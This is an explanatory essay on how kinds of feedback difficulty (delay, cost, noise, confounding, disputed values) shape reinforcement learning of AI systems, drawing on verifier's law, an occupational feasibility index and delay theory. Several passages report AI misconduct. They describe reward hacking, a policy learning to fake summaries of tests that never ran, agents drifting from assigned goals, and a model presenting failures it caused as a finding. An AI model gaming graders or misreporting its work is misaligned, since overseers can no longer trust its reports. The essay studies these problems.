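# Which kinds of feedback difficulty most distort what a trained AI system learns

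## How feedback trains a system, and five ways it can be difficult

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores for them. The person or program giving the scores only has to tell better attempts from worse ones, and doesn't need to supply a correct answer. Developers use the method in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

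What such a system learns depends on the scores, which can arrive late, cost too much, contain random mistakes, reward something that merely accompanies good work, or rest on disputed values. Researchers disagree about which of these problems most distorts what the system learns.

### From attempt to update

The system in training is the *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A *grader* (many papers say "verifier") gives each attempt a numerical score, the reward. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. An update then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats.

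Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the cycle with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. At first it flips the switch at random and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room earns more points than heating a warm one, so the updates make heating more likely when the room is cold, and after many rounds the thermostat behaves sensibly.

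With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the attempt is usually a whole response, which gets a single reward. The policy starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and this "reward model" then grades the policy's responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the responses, for instance by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code against tests.

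Either grader can be wrong. The *true reward* is the score an attempt should get given what the designer intended, and the *proxy reward* is the score the grader gives. A *false positive* is a bad attempt that gets rewarded, and a *false negative* is a good attempt that doesn't.

The usual way to compute the update is the *policy gradient*. A policy consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For any response y to a prompt x, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge θ so that y becomes more likely. The policy gradient takes that direction and scales it by how good the response was:

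Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y, and the term with ∇ is the direction that raises it. A is the *advantage*, the reward minus what the policy earns on average. The update makes a response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the same gradient as in ordinary training on example text, except that the examples are the model's own responses, each weighted by its reward. Subtracting the average leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, as Lambert shows, but makes updates much less erratic.

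RLVR usually gets its average from a group. The policy answers the same question several times, the grader marks every answer, and each answer competes with its siblings. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, write the advantage of the i-th answer as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero):

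Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

If the grader accepts one of four answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the grader accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the system learns nothing from the question.

Neither formula includes the reason an answer scored well, so the update makes the whole response more likely, including its opening phrase and layout as well as its sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

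### Five difficulties

*Latency* is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the feedback on it. A gardener who prunes an apple tree in January finds out in autumn whether the cuts were wise, and by then many other things have happened to the tree. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an AI training environment with the same problem. The policy searches for information and estimates the probability of a future event. The environment stores the searches and the forecast, and computes the reward only after the event's outcome is known.

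*Cost* is the money, labour or compute needed to grade one attempt. A manufacturer, for example, has to wreck a car body to learn how it behaves in a crash. In RLVR, the most accurate grader may be a leading language model, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) notes that using one can be prohibitively expensive. Training also needs many grades. Even the paper's small arithmetic experiments use 256 attempts at every step.

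*Random noise* is grading error that is independent of the attempt once its true quality is fixed. People produce plenty of it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, report that when the same software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average. In RLHF, a rater's finger may slip and pick the worse response. (Low noise, along with speed, is on the AI researcher Jason Wei's list of properties that make a task easy to verify.)

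Random errors can still favour one direction. A grader that accepts every good attempt and, at random, one bad attempt in five is too generous on average, and a statistician would call it biased. Its errors still count as random noise because no feature of a bad attempt makes it more likely to be accepted. Theorists can summarise such a grader by J, its acceptance rate for good attempts minus its acceptance rate for bad ones (here 0.8). *Systematic error*, by contrast, depends on some feature of the question or the attempt. For example, a checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will do so every time.

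*Confounding* occurs when reward is linked to something other than quality, so the learner cannot tell which of the two earned it. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting that they would fall ill. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading typhoid. The feedback was accurate, since the patients did fall ill, but each case strengthened his belief in a false theory.

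The standard AI example is length. Longer answers look more helpful to raters, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the common sources of error in preference data. If the good answers in training are also the long ones, it is impossible to tell from the reward whether the content or the length earned it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies come to inflate traits like this, which correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

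*Value-ladenness* means that the right grade depends on values about which informed people differ. Two parents may agree on every fact about a party and still disagree on whether their fourteen-year-old should go. Similarly, two raters may disagree on whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is politically neutral, and more time and better information might not bring them into agreement.

### Where the borders blur

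Real tasks usually combine several of these difficulties. Forecasting, the example of latency above, also has noisy feedback. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess may turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose a policy gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen. According to Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, this alone is not evidence of a mistake, since about 30% of such events should fail to happen if the policy's probabilities are right. Checking those probabilities requires a large collection of forecasts, which means waiting for many outcomes instead of one.

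High cost also tends to turn into another kind of difficulty. When accurate grading is too expensive, developers seldom stop training; they switch to a cheaper grader. Egashira and colleagues mention smaller models and programs that inspect code without running it, both of which can make systematic errors. The switch solves the budget problem, at least nominally, but it can expose the policy to those errors during training.

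Whether an error is random can depend on how many graders there are. In a study of randomly assigned asylum cases, one American judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Kahneman and colleagues count this difference as noise. The randomness comes from which judge each applicant is assigned. If a policy learned from just one of those judges, the same preferences would shape every grade, and the error would no longer be random.

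Noise and differences in values are the hardest difficulties to tell apart, because both show up in the data as raters who disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work on language data in which disagreement reflects ambiguity or a real plurality of values, though engineers have often treated it as measurement error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some disagreement may reflect neither. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. These raters might share all their values and be answering different questions. Others may have no opinion and choose an answer because the form requires one. Such answers don't necessarily cancel out. When the team removed the least consistent raters from its data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

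### Learning more slowly, or learning something else

A difficulty in feedback may only slow learning. With enough training, the policy then learns what it would have learned from an accurate, prompt and free grader, so more data or compute will make up for the difficulty. But a difficulty may also lead the policy to settle on different behavior, however long it trains. Extra training then does not help and may well make things worse. Most of the dispute over feedback is about which difficulties have which effect.

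Egashira and colleagues describe RLVR in terms that fit the distinction. Training is *delayed* if true reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect grader but eventually reaches a similar level. It *plateaus* if true reward rises and then stops short, and it *collapses* if true reward eventually falls. In psychology, Hogarth and colleagues draw a similar contrast for human learners. A learning environment remains "kind" if only random error separates what people experience from what they later have to predict. It is "wicked" if the mismatch is systematic, in which case larger samples might not help.

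Feedback problems that slow learning are harder to separate from those that distort it in practice than in theory, because real training has to end at some point. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that responses of middling quality can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time, even when the rewards are correct. A developer who runs out of money during such a stall is left with a mediocre model. Gupta and Joshi likewise find that random errors, which mostly slow learning, lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget.

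When a policy does learn something else, the reward may be at fault. *Reward misspecification* means that the best policy under the proxy reward differs from the best policy under the true reward. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any proxy that fails to preserve the true ranking of responses. Suppose a grader ranks three essays and swaps the second-best and the worst. The reward is misspecified in the broader sense but not the narrower one, because a policy that always writes the best essay still scores highest. Misspecification in the narrower sense can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains proxy reward without doing the intended task.

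*Misgeneralization* can happen even when the grader is flawless. A system misgeneralizes when it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after training in which that goal matched the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a simulated mouse whose task is to reach cheese. In many training levels the cheese is in the corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. The researchers then tested mice on levels that separate the two goals, and scored them on each. Where the mice did badly at reaching the cheese, they did well at reaching the corner, although no mouse had ever been rewarded for reaching the corner itself.

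That competence distinguishes misgeneralization from ordinary failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts misgeneralization with the case of an agent that stops doing anything useful in unfamiliar surroundings. The definition concerns only behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes explicit that the system need not represent the goal or desire it.

*Goal drift* is a shift during training in what a system tends to pursue, away from what its designers intended. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, also use the phrase for finished models that stray from their goal in the middle of a long task. They told models to run a simulated investment fund for one goal, such as low emissions, and then sent them emails and news stories that favoured another, such as profit. All four models strayed to some degree.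 Unlike drift in training, this did not change the models' parameters, so a new conversation would begin with the original tendencies intact.

### A policy with two methods

A small example shows the difference between learning more slowly and learning something different. A policy can answer questions by method A, which is right 60% of the time, or by method B, which is right 30% of the time. It starts out using A 90% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57%. Training changes only how often the policy picks each method.

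With a perfect grader, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.57. Method A then has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.57 = +0.03, and method B has one of 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. B's advantage is nine times the size of A's, but B comes up only one-ninth as often. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on an option is its probability times its advantage. The push is 0.9 × 0.03 = +0.027 for A and 0.1 × (−0.27) = −0.027 for B, so the two are equal and opposite.

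The policy therefore moves towards A, but more and more slowly. When it uses A in 99% of attempts, the push has shrunk to about 0.003 because B turns up too rarely to provide much contrast, so learning is slow near the end even with perfect feedback. The policy's accuracy starts at 57% and approaches 60%, which it can never exceed. A policy that somehow learned to use only B would be right 30% of the time, so training can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points but could lower it by as many as 27.

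## The view that verifiability is a single scale

One answer to the dispute is that the five difficulties are really one. Each makes an attempt harder to check, and training goes worse as checking gets harder. On this view, the total difficulty of checking matters more than whether it comes from slow feedback or disputed values.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei starts by comparing how hard it is to solve a problem with how hard it is to check a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and hardly any time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can invent a diet, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

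His "verifier's law" holds that AI gets easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good. Value-laden tasks fail here.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds, which rules out long latency.
- Scale: a grader can check many solutions at once, which high cost prevents.
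- Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible. Random noise, systematic error and confounding all count against a task here.
- Continuous reward: the grader can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Continuous reward doesn't correspond to any of the five difficulties, but it matters for the group method of RLVR. When every answer in a group fails, a pass-or-fail grader gives the policy no signal about how to improve, but a grader that could rank the answers still would.

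Wei argues that the law holds because these properties maximise how much a network learns. Fast checking allows many updates, and accurate checking puts a lot of signal into each one. He points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a sophisticated form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, and a program can measure any proposed solution.

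Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker. Nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But he observes that a benchmark without those properties would have trouble becoming popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with.

Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar position in *Verifiability* (November 2025) by comparing neural networks with earlier software. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers instead write an objective, and training searches for a network that meets it. Karpathy argues that the best predictor is now whether an AI system can "practice" the task. This requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt),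 efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one).

Karpathy's requirement that a task be resettable is not on Wei's list, and it excludes a lot of work. A negotiator, for example, can't restart a negotiation to try a different opening offer. For tasks that don't meet his conditions, Karpathy thinks developers have to rely on imitating human examples, or hope that skill at checkable tasks carries over. He uses this to explain why language models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and code and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

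### Scoring the American economy

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) quantifies this idea by rating how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 tasks from a US government database covering 894 occupations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the tasks. It first classified each task by whether it requires a physical body. Tasks that do, 43.9% of those scored, received a zero.

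The model then gave each remaining task eight scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favourable to training. The eight dimensions are:

- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one instance to the next
- how few decisions it requires in sequence
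- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

The researchers averaged the eight scores and rescaled the result to create an RL Feasibility Index from 0 to 100. They scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers and stonemasons were among the 47 occupations that scored zero. Chief executives and musicians scored low, and power plant operators scored high, relative to how much language models can already help them.

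The best statistical support for a single scale comes from how the eight scores move together. If a school marks pupils in eight subjects, and those who do well in one tend to do well in all, a single number per pupil can summarize most of their marks, which it couldn't do if the subjects were unrelated. Principal component analysis measures where a set of scores falls between these extremes. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from case to case (the first principal component) and calculates that sum's share of the total variation.

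Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that, among the 10,045 tasks that passed the physical test, the first principal component explains 69% of the variance in the eight standardised scores. This share would be 12.5% if the scores were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. All eight dimensions contribute positively to the component, with feedback, verification and simulability contributing most. So a task that is easy to verify also tends to be easy to simulate and to give frequent feedback, and one number captures most of the variation in the eight scores.

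The second component accounts for another 13.2% and consists almost entirely of tool access, which correlates only weakly with the other seven dimensions (−0.03 to 0.26). Tool access concerns how the system operates the software, so someone who believes feedback difficulty is a single scale can reasonably leave it out. The other seven dimensions are then even closer to one scale.

None of these figures comes from training a model on the tasks, so they don't show whether such a ranking predicts training results.

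### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

If verifiability drives progress, models should be strongest where checking is easy, and in 2026 they are. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The strategy video game Slay the Spire meets all three of Karpathy's conditions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had trouble beating it six months ago and now win more than nine in ten runs at its basic difficulty setting.

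The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven open-ended tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

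Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. This fits Karpathy's account fairly well, since training on checkable tasks could raise benchmark scores a lot but carry over only partly to open-ended work.

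In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

These comparisons are suggestive, but nobody varied checkability while holding the rest of the task fixed. Open-ended tasks may also depend more on unwritten context, or have fewer good examples to learn from. And some tasks with a measurable result are still hard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers. The agents could run experiments to test their ideas, and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time doing so. Their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

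Wei could reply that a check that takes a whole training run is neither fast nor scalable. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers another explanation, in a theoretical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. It treats verifiability and novelty as separate dimensions, on the grounds that checking whether an answer is correct does not reveal what the correct answer is. In this model, better checking reduces the human effort per unit of work, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job.

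### Two graders with the same noise

Wei defines low noise as a tight correlation between a grader's verdict and the quality of the work, but two graders with the same correlation can have very different effects on training. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a coding task and half are good. A careless grader accepts all 500 good attempts and a random 50 of the bad ones. A gullible grader also accepts all the good attempts, plus the 50 bad ones that end with a confident summary of tests that never ran. The correlation is about 0.90 for both graders.

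Under the careless grader, a bad attempt gets a tenth of a point on average regardless of its content, so good work always scores higher on average. Under the gullible grader, a bad attempt with the right summary gets full marks. If such summaries are easier to produce than working code, training may well teach the policy to write them. The correlation of 0.90 applies to attempts made before training, and it would fall as these summaries became more common.

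*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, proposes measurements that would detect the problem. One compares the grader's error on attempts from the beginning of training with its error on attempts from the end. Another involves searching deliberately for bad attempts that the grader accepts. Robotics researchers have not yet tried this search on a learned grader.

Graders also differ in the kind of error they make. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds graders for AI agents' tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, when the generated graders erred, they mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official graders more often accepted wrong ones. Both kinds of grader could get the same score on a single scale of noise, even though one fails to reward good work and the other rewards bad work.

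A defender of the single scale can make the measure stricter by scoring a grader on the attempts most likely to fool it. The result is still one number, but it depends on how hard the policy searches for the grader's weaknesses, so it is no longer a property of the task alone.

### When one bad score is fatal

The RL Feasibility Index averages eight dimensions, so high scores on some can offset a very low score on another. A task that scores 1 for verification and 10 on the other seven gets 87.5, while a task that scores 8 on all eight gets 77.8. The index therefore ranks the first task higher, even though almost nobody can grade it.

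Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights partly by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no better suited to training than one that is perfectly simulable but impossible to verify. That seems right, but it counts against averaging, because both tasks are badly suited to training and an average would rate both highly. The researchers also call simulability a prerequisite for practical training, but give it only one eighth of the weight in the score.

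Such lopsided tasks should be rare when the scores are so closely correlated. There is at least a hint of the problem in the results, though. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink themselves give psychotherapy as an example of work whose outcomes professionals dispute, and yet mental health counselors and family therapists come out five to seven points above the median occupation. (The median is low because so much physical work scores zero, which probably explains part of this.)

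Ranking each task by its worst score is the obvious fix, and it would require few changes. The model is already instructed to predict the "binding constraint", the dimension that will score lowest. Wei's law needs even less fixing, because its strongest prediction is about tasks that have all the properties at once. However, the ranking is correct only if different problems with the same score do the same harm. It treats two tasks with a worst score of 3 as equally difficult, even if one has late feedback and the other has a grader that rewards the wrong thing. According to the rival views, these problems do different amounts of harm.

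Some theorists doubt that differences in verifiability are differences of degree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates tasks on which people could in principle agree from tasks on which some disagreement is irreducible, and proves that no grader with fixed yes-or-no verdicts can always be right on the second kind. But it also treats the noise in human labels as proportional to the amount of disagreement, so someone who holds the single-scale view can still place a slightly disputed task a little below an undisputed one.

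### Eight scores from one request

The 69% may also partly reflect how the annotator scored the tasks. Gemini gave all eight scores for a task in a single response, after writing a short overall assessment. People who judge something on several counts at once tend to let a general impression influence each score, and a language model could do the same. Some of the overlap also comes from the definitions, because one dimension covers how someone could verify the result and another covers whether a grader can inspect it.

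Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models and found that task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. This makes it unlikely that the ranking is specific to Gemini, but three models given the same instructions could be biased in the same way. Physical tasks also inflate the agreement, since the models mostly agree on which tasks get zero. This effect is large in a comparison with an older index by Eloundou and colleagues, which measures how far language models can speed up each task. The two indices correlate at 0.91 across occupations, but at only 0.38 when physical tasks are excluded.

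The defenders' best reply is that tool access did not rise and fall with the other dimensions, as it would have if Gemini had simply given every task eight similar marks. The dimensions can also be related in real tasks for ordinary reasons. Payroll work, for example, follows written rules on a computer, so it is easy to simulate and easy to check. Scoring each dimension in a separate request, or having human experts do it, would show how much of the 69% remains.

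### Fast progress, but at what?

Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes mathematics, code and the "amount of time spent watching videos". A video platform can count minutes exactly, for millions of viewers a day, so a recommendation system gets plenty of practice. But if the company wants people to be glad they watched, the system may be rapidly getting better at something else. How easily a system can be trained is therefore a separate question from whether it learns what the designer intended.

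*No Free Checker* proposes measuring the second outcome by scoring the trained policy with a separate panel of evaluations. The measure is the panel's gain divided by the gain on the training grader. If the training score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the ratio is 0.25, and most of the apparent progress came from satisfying the grader.

Wei can fairly answer that his low-noise condition refers to the quality of the solution. Minutes watched are a poor measure of satisfaction, so satisfying viewers was never an easy task to verify. This answer preserves the law but makes it harder to apply. A developer can no longer place a task on the scale just by how quickly a grader runs and how little it costs, but also has to know how well the grader matches the true reward. That is hard to find out for the tasks where a grader has to substitute for the true reward.

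The other answer is to build better checks. Wei stresses that preparation can make a task more verifiable, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or thorough tests for a program. Models may also help with the checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to open-ended advanced mathematics problems, and each judged steps correctly more often than it produced correct ones. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy at checking rises with their accuracy at solving, so they tend to be the least reliable graders on the tasks where they most need training.

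*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to move legal reasoning up the scale of verifiability. A language model would write an argument, and a formal checker would accept or reject it, as already happens with mathematical proofs. The verdicts would serve as rewards. The checker could establish that a conclusion follows from the rules encoded in the checker, but someone would still have to decide whether those rules capture what the statute means, and a mistaken rule would affect every reward that depends on it.

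## The view that delay is the main obstacle

Even a perfectly accurate grader can't help train an AI system until it returns a verdict. For much of the work people would like AI to do, such as managing a project or treating a chronic illness, that can take months. If delay is the main obstacle, AI should improve quickly at tasks that can be graded quickly and much more slowly at others, however accurate the graders become.

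"Delay" can mean three things. The verdict on an attempt may arrive after the policy has made other attempts. A single verdict may cover a long chain of actions. Or the policy may have changed by the time the trainer uses the verdict, so the update relies on attempts by an outdated version. A month-long software project graded only once, at the end, can involve all three, but each has its own theory and remedies.

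### Waiting for verdicts

Theorists usually measure the effect of delay by *regret*, the reward a learner loses over a period compared with always acting optimally. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) find that delay adds to regret in *stochastic* problems and multiplies it in *adversarial* ones. In a stochastic problem, each option keeps the same chance of success. In an adversarial problem, the rewards may change in any way from one attempt to the next, and regret is measured against the best single option in hindsight.

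The policy with two methods shows why delay has only an additive effect in the stochastic case. Method A is right 60% of the time and method B 30%. Suppose every verdict now arrives 100 attempts late. Joulani and colleagues wrap a learning algorithm designed for instant feedback in a procedure that stores verdicts as they arrive. When the algorithm selects B, the procedure gives it a stored verdict on B. If none is stored, the procedure keeps using B until a verdict arrives.

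The algorithm inside therefore receives the same kind of verdicts, in the same kind of order, as it would without delay. The delay reduces accuracy only through the extra uses of B during the wait. At most 100 verdicts on B can be outstanding at once, and each use of B instead of A yields 0.3 fewer right answers on average, so the delay loses at most 100 × 0.3 = 30 right answers. This lowers accuracy by up to three percentage points over 1,000 attempts, and by up to 0.003 percentage points over a million.

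The theorem also covers unequal waits. If they vary at random around an average of 100 attempts, its limit on outstanding verdicts rises to about 203 over a million attempts, and the maximum number of right answers lost to the delay rises to about 61. These guarantees hold for the wrapper and some similar algorithms, but not automatically for the policy gradient.

In adversarial problems, a verdict may be out of date when it arrives. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running many copies of the learner in rotation. With a delay of 100, there are 101 copies, and each makes a new attempt only after receiving the verdict on its last one. Each copy therefore learns as if there were no delay, but from only 1/101 of the attempts. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of attempts, regret with delay is about ten times as large (√101). The average regret per attempt still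 shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) refines this result for tasks with many steps. It proves that the extra regret grows with the square root of the total delay, summed over all attempts. If 10,000 verdicts each arrive 100 attempts late, the total delay is a million and its square root is 1,000. That is ten times the square root of 10,000, so delay matters about as much as in the older result. But the extra regret doesn't grow with the number of possible situations and actions, so delay may account for little of the regret in a large problem. Kulkarni and colleagues also add delay on purpose, so that their algorithm can judge each policy using later attempts. These give a better estimate than past attempts do, and the algorithm improves on the best earlier guarantee.

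Training on a fixed set of questions is close to the stochastic case, while setting prices against competitors who react is closer to the adversarial one. In both cases, the theory measures time in attempts, not days. A farmer can test 1,000 treatments on 1,000 plots in one season, but 20 rounds of improvement, each based on the last round's results, take 20 seasons, even if the regret is small. Delay may well be the main obstacle to work like this, although the farmer should eventually reach the same treatment as someone with instant results.

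### One verdict for a long chain of actions

A coding agent that edits forty files and then fails its tests gets one result for hundreds of decisions. Working out which decisions caused the failure is the *credit assignment problem*. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is especially acute in long tasks, where many different combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

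A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the policy gradient update applies the response's single advantage to every token, without identifying which ones caused the result. After a failure, the update makes the good steps less likely along with the bad ones. These errors cancel out over many attempts, but longer chains of steps need more attempts.

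Suppose a task has 101 steps, each a choice between left and right, and the policy starts by choosing at random. Only one step matters, and the policy succeeds if it turns right at that step. A success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. At even odds, the gradient towards "right" is +0.5 after a right turn and −0.5 after a left turn. At the step that matters, successes follow right turns and failures follow left turns, so the product of the advantage and the gradient is always +0.25.

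Each of the other 100 steps gets a push of +0.25 or −0.25 at random. The sum of these pushes has a typical size of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5, ten times as large as the useful push. Averaging over 100 attempts shrinks this noise to the size of the useful push. With 401 steps, it would take 400 attempts. The variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the length of the chain, and so does the number of attempts needed. But the pushes on the irrelevant steps average zero, so a longer chain makes the update noisier without changing its expected direction.

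### How little information a verdict carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord (2025) estimates how much a model can learn from each token it writes. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000, so Ord puts the rate at under one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that a model uses about a million tokens per attempt on agent tasks that would take a person an hour or two, which lowers the rate to under one bit per million tokens.

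Ordinary training on text provides far more information per token than training on reasoning problems. The model predicts each token and immediately sees the correct one, which Ord estimates gives it about three bits of information even late in training. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, compared with one bit for a reasoning problem of the same length.

Ord calls these figures upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in a text. Much of that information, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, is hardly worth learning, whereas it is nearly always worth knowing whether a task succeeded. A grader that gives partial credit can also provide more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few.

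In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looks for the inefficiency in published results. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord extrapolates that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to produce that larger gain. This fits the estimate of information per token, but the curves come mainly from one company's models, and they would also flatten if the easier problems ran out first.

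Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that most verdicts carry much less than a bit. The amount depends on how often the policy succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, an average verdict carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result provides one bit of information on average when the model has a 50% chance of success, but only 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%, because failure is already expected. Showing the model the correct answer in the 1% case would provide 6.6 bits. In Patel's example, a model has to complete "The sky is" and learns only that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

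Updates also become erratic when success is rare. If the group method samples eight answers per question and each has a 1% chance of being right, about 92% of groups contain no right answer and produce no update. The occasional success causes a sudden large update.

Patel's argument is about rare success rather than task length, but success is often rare on long tasks. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only 0.6% of attempts. Developers can partly avoid this problem by starting with easier tasks and raising the difficulty as the policy improves, or by having the policy play against copies of itself, which keeps its success rate near 50%. Patel also grants that the few bits from reinforcement learning are more valuable than those from text, because they bear directly on how to do the task.

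The idea that slow feedback increases the computation needed for training was already central to a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her term "effective horizon length" means roughly how much experience a system needs before feedback shows whether a change has made it better or worse. If each data point takes a year of experience instead of a second, the same number of data points requires about 32 million times as much experience and proportionally more computation.

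Cotra's forecast for human-level AI centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her largest error was to expect training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Her assumptions about the horizon were probably not to blame, since keeping only the version of her model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes its estimates. The failed forecast is therefore weak evidence for or against the importance of delay.

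### Step-by-step grades and final totals

A single verdict on a whole attempt carries little information, which seems to be a good reason to grade every step instead. Researchers call this *process supervision*, and they call grading only the finished attempt *outcome supervision*. Process supervision is expensive if people do the grading, and theorists have asked how much it helps.

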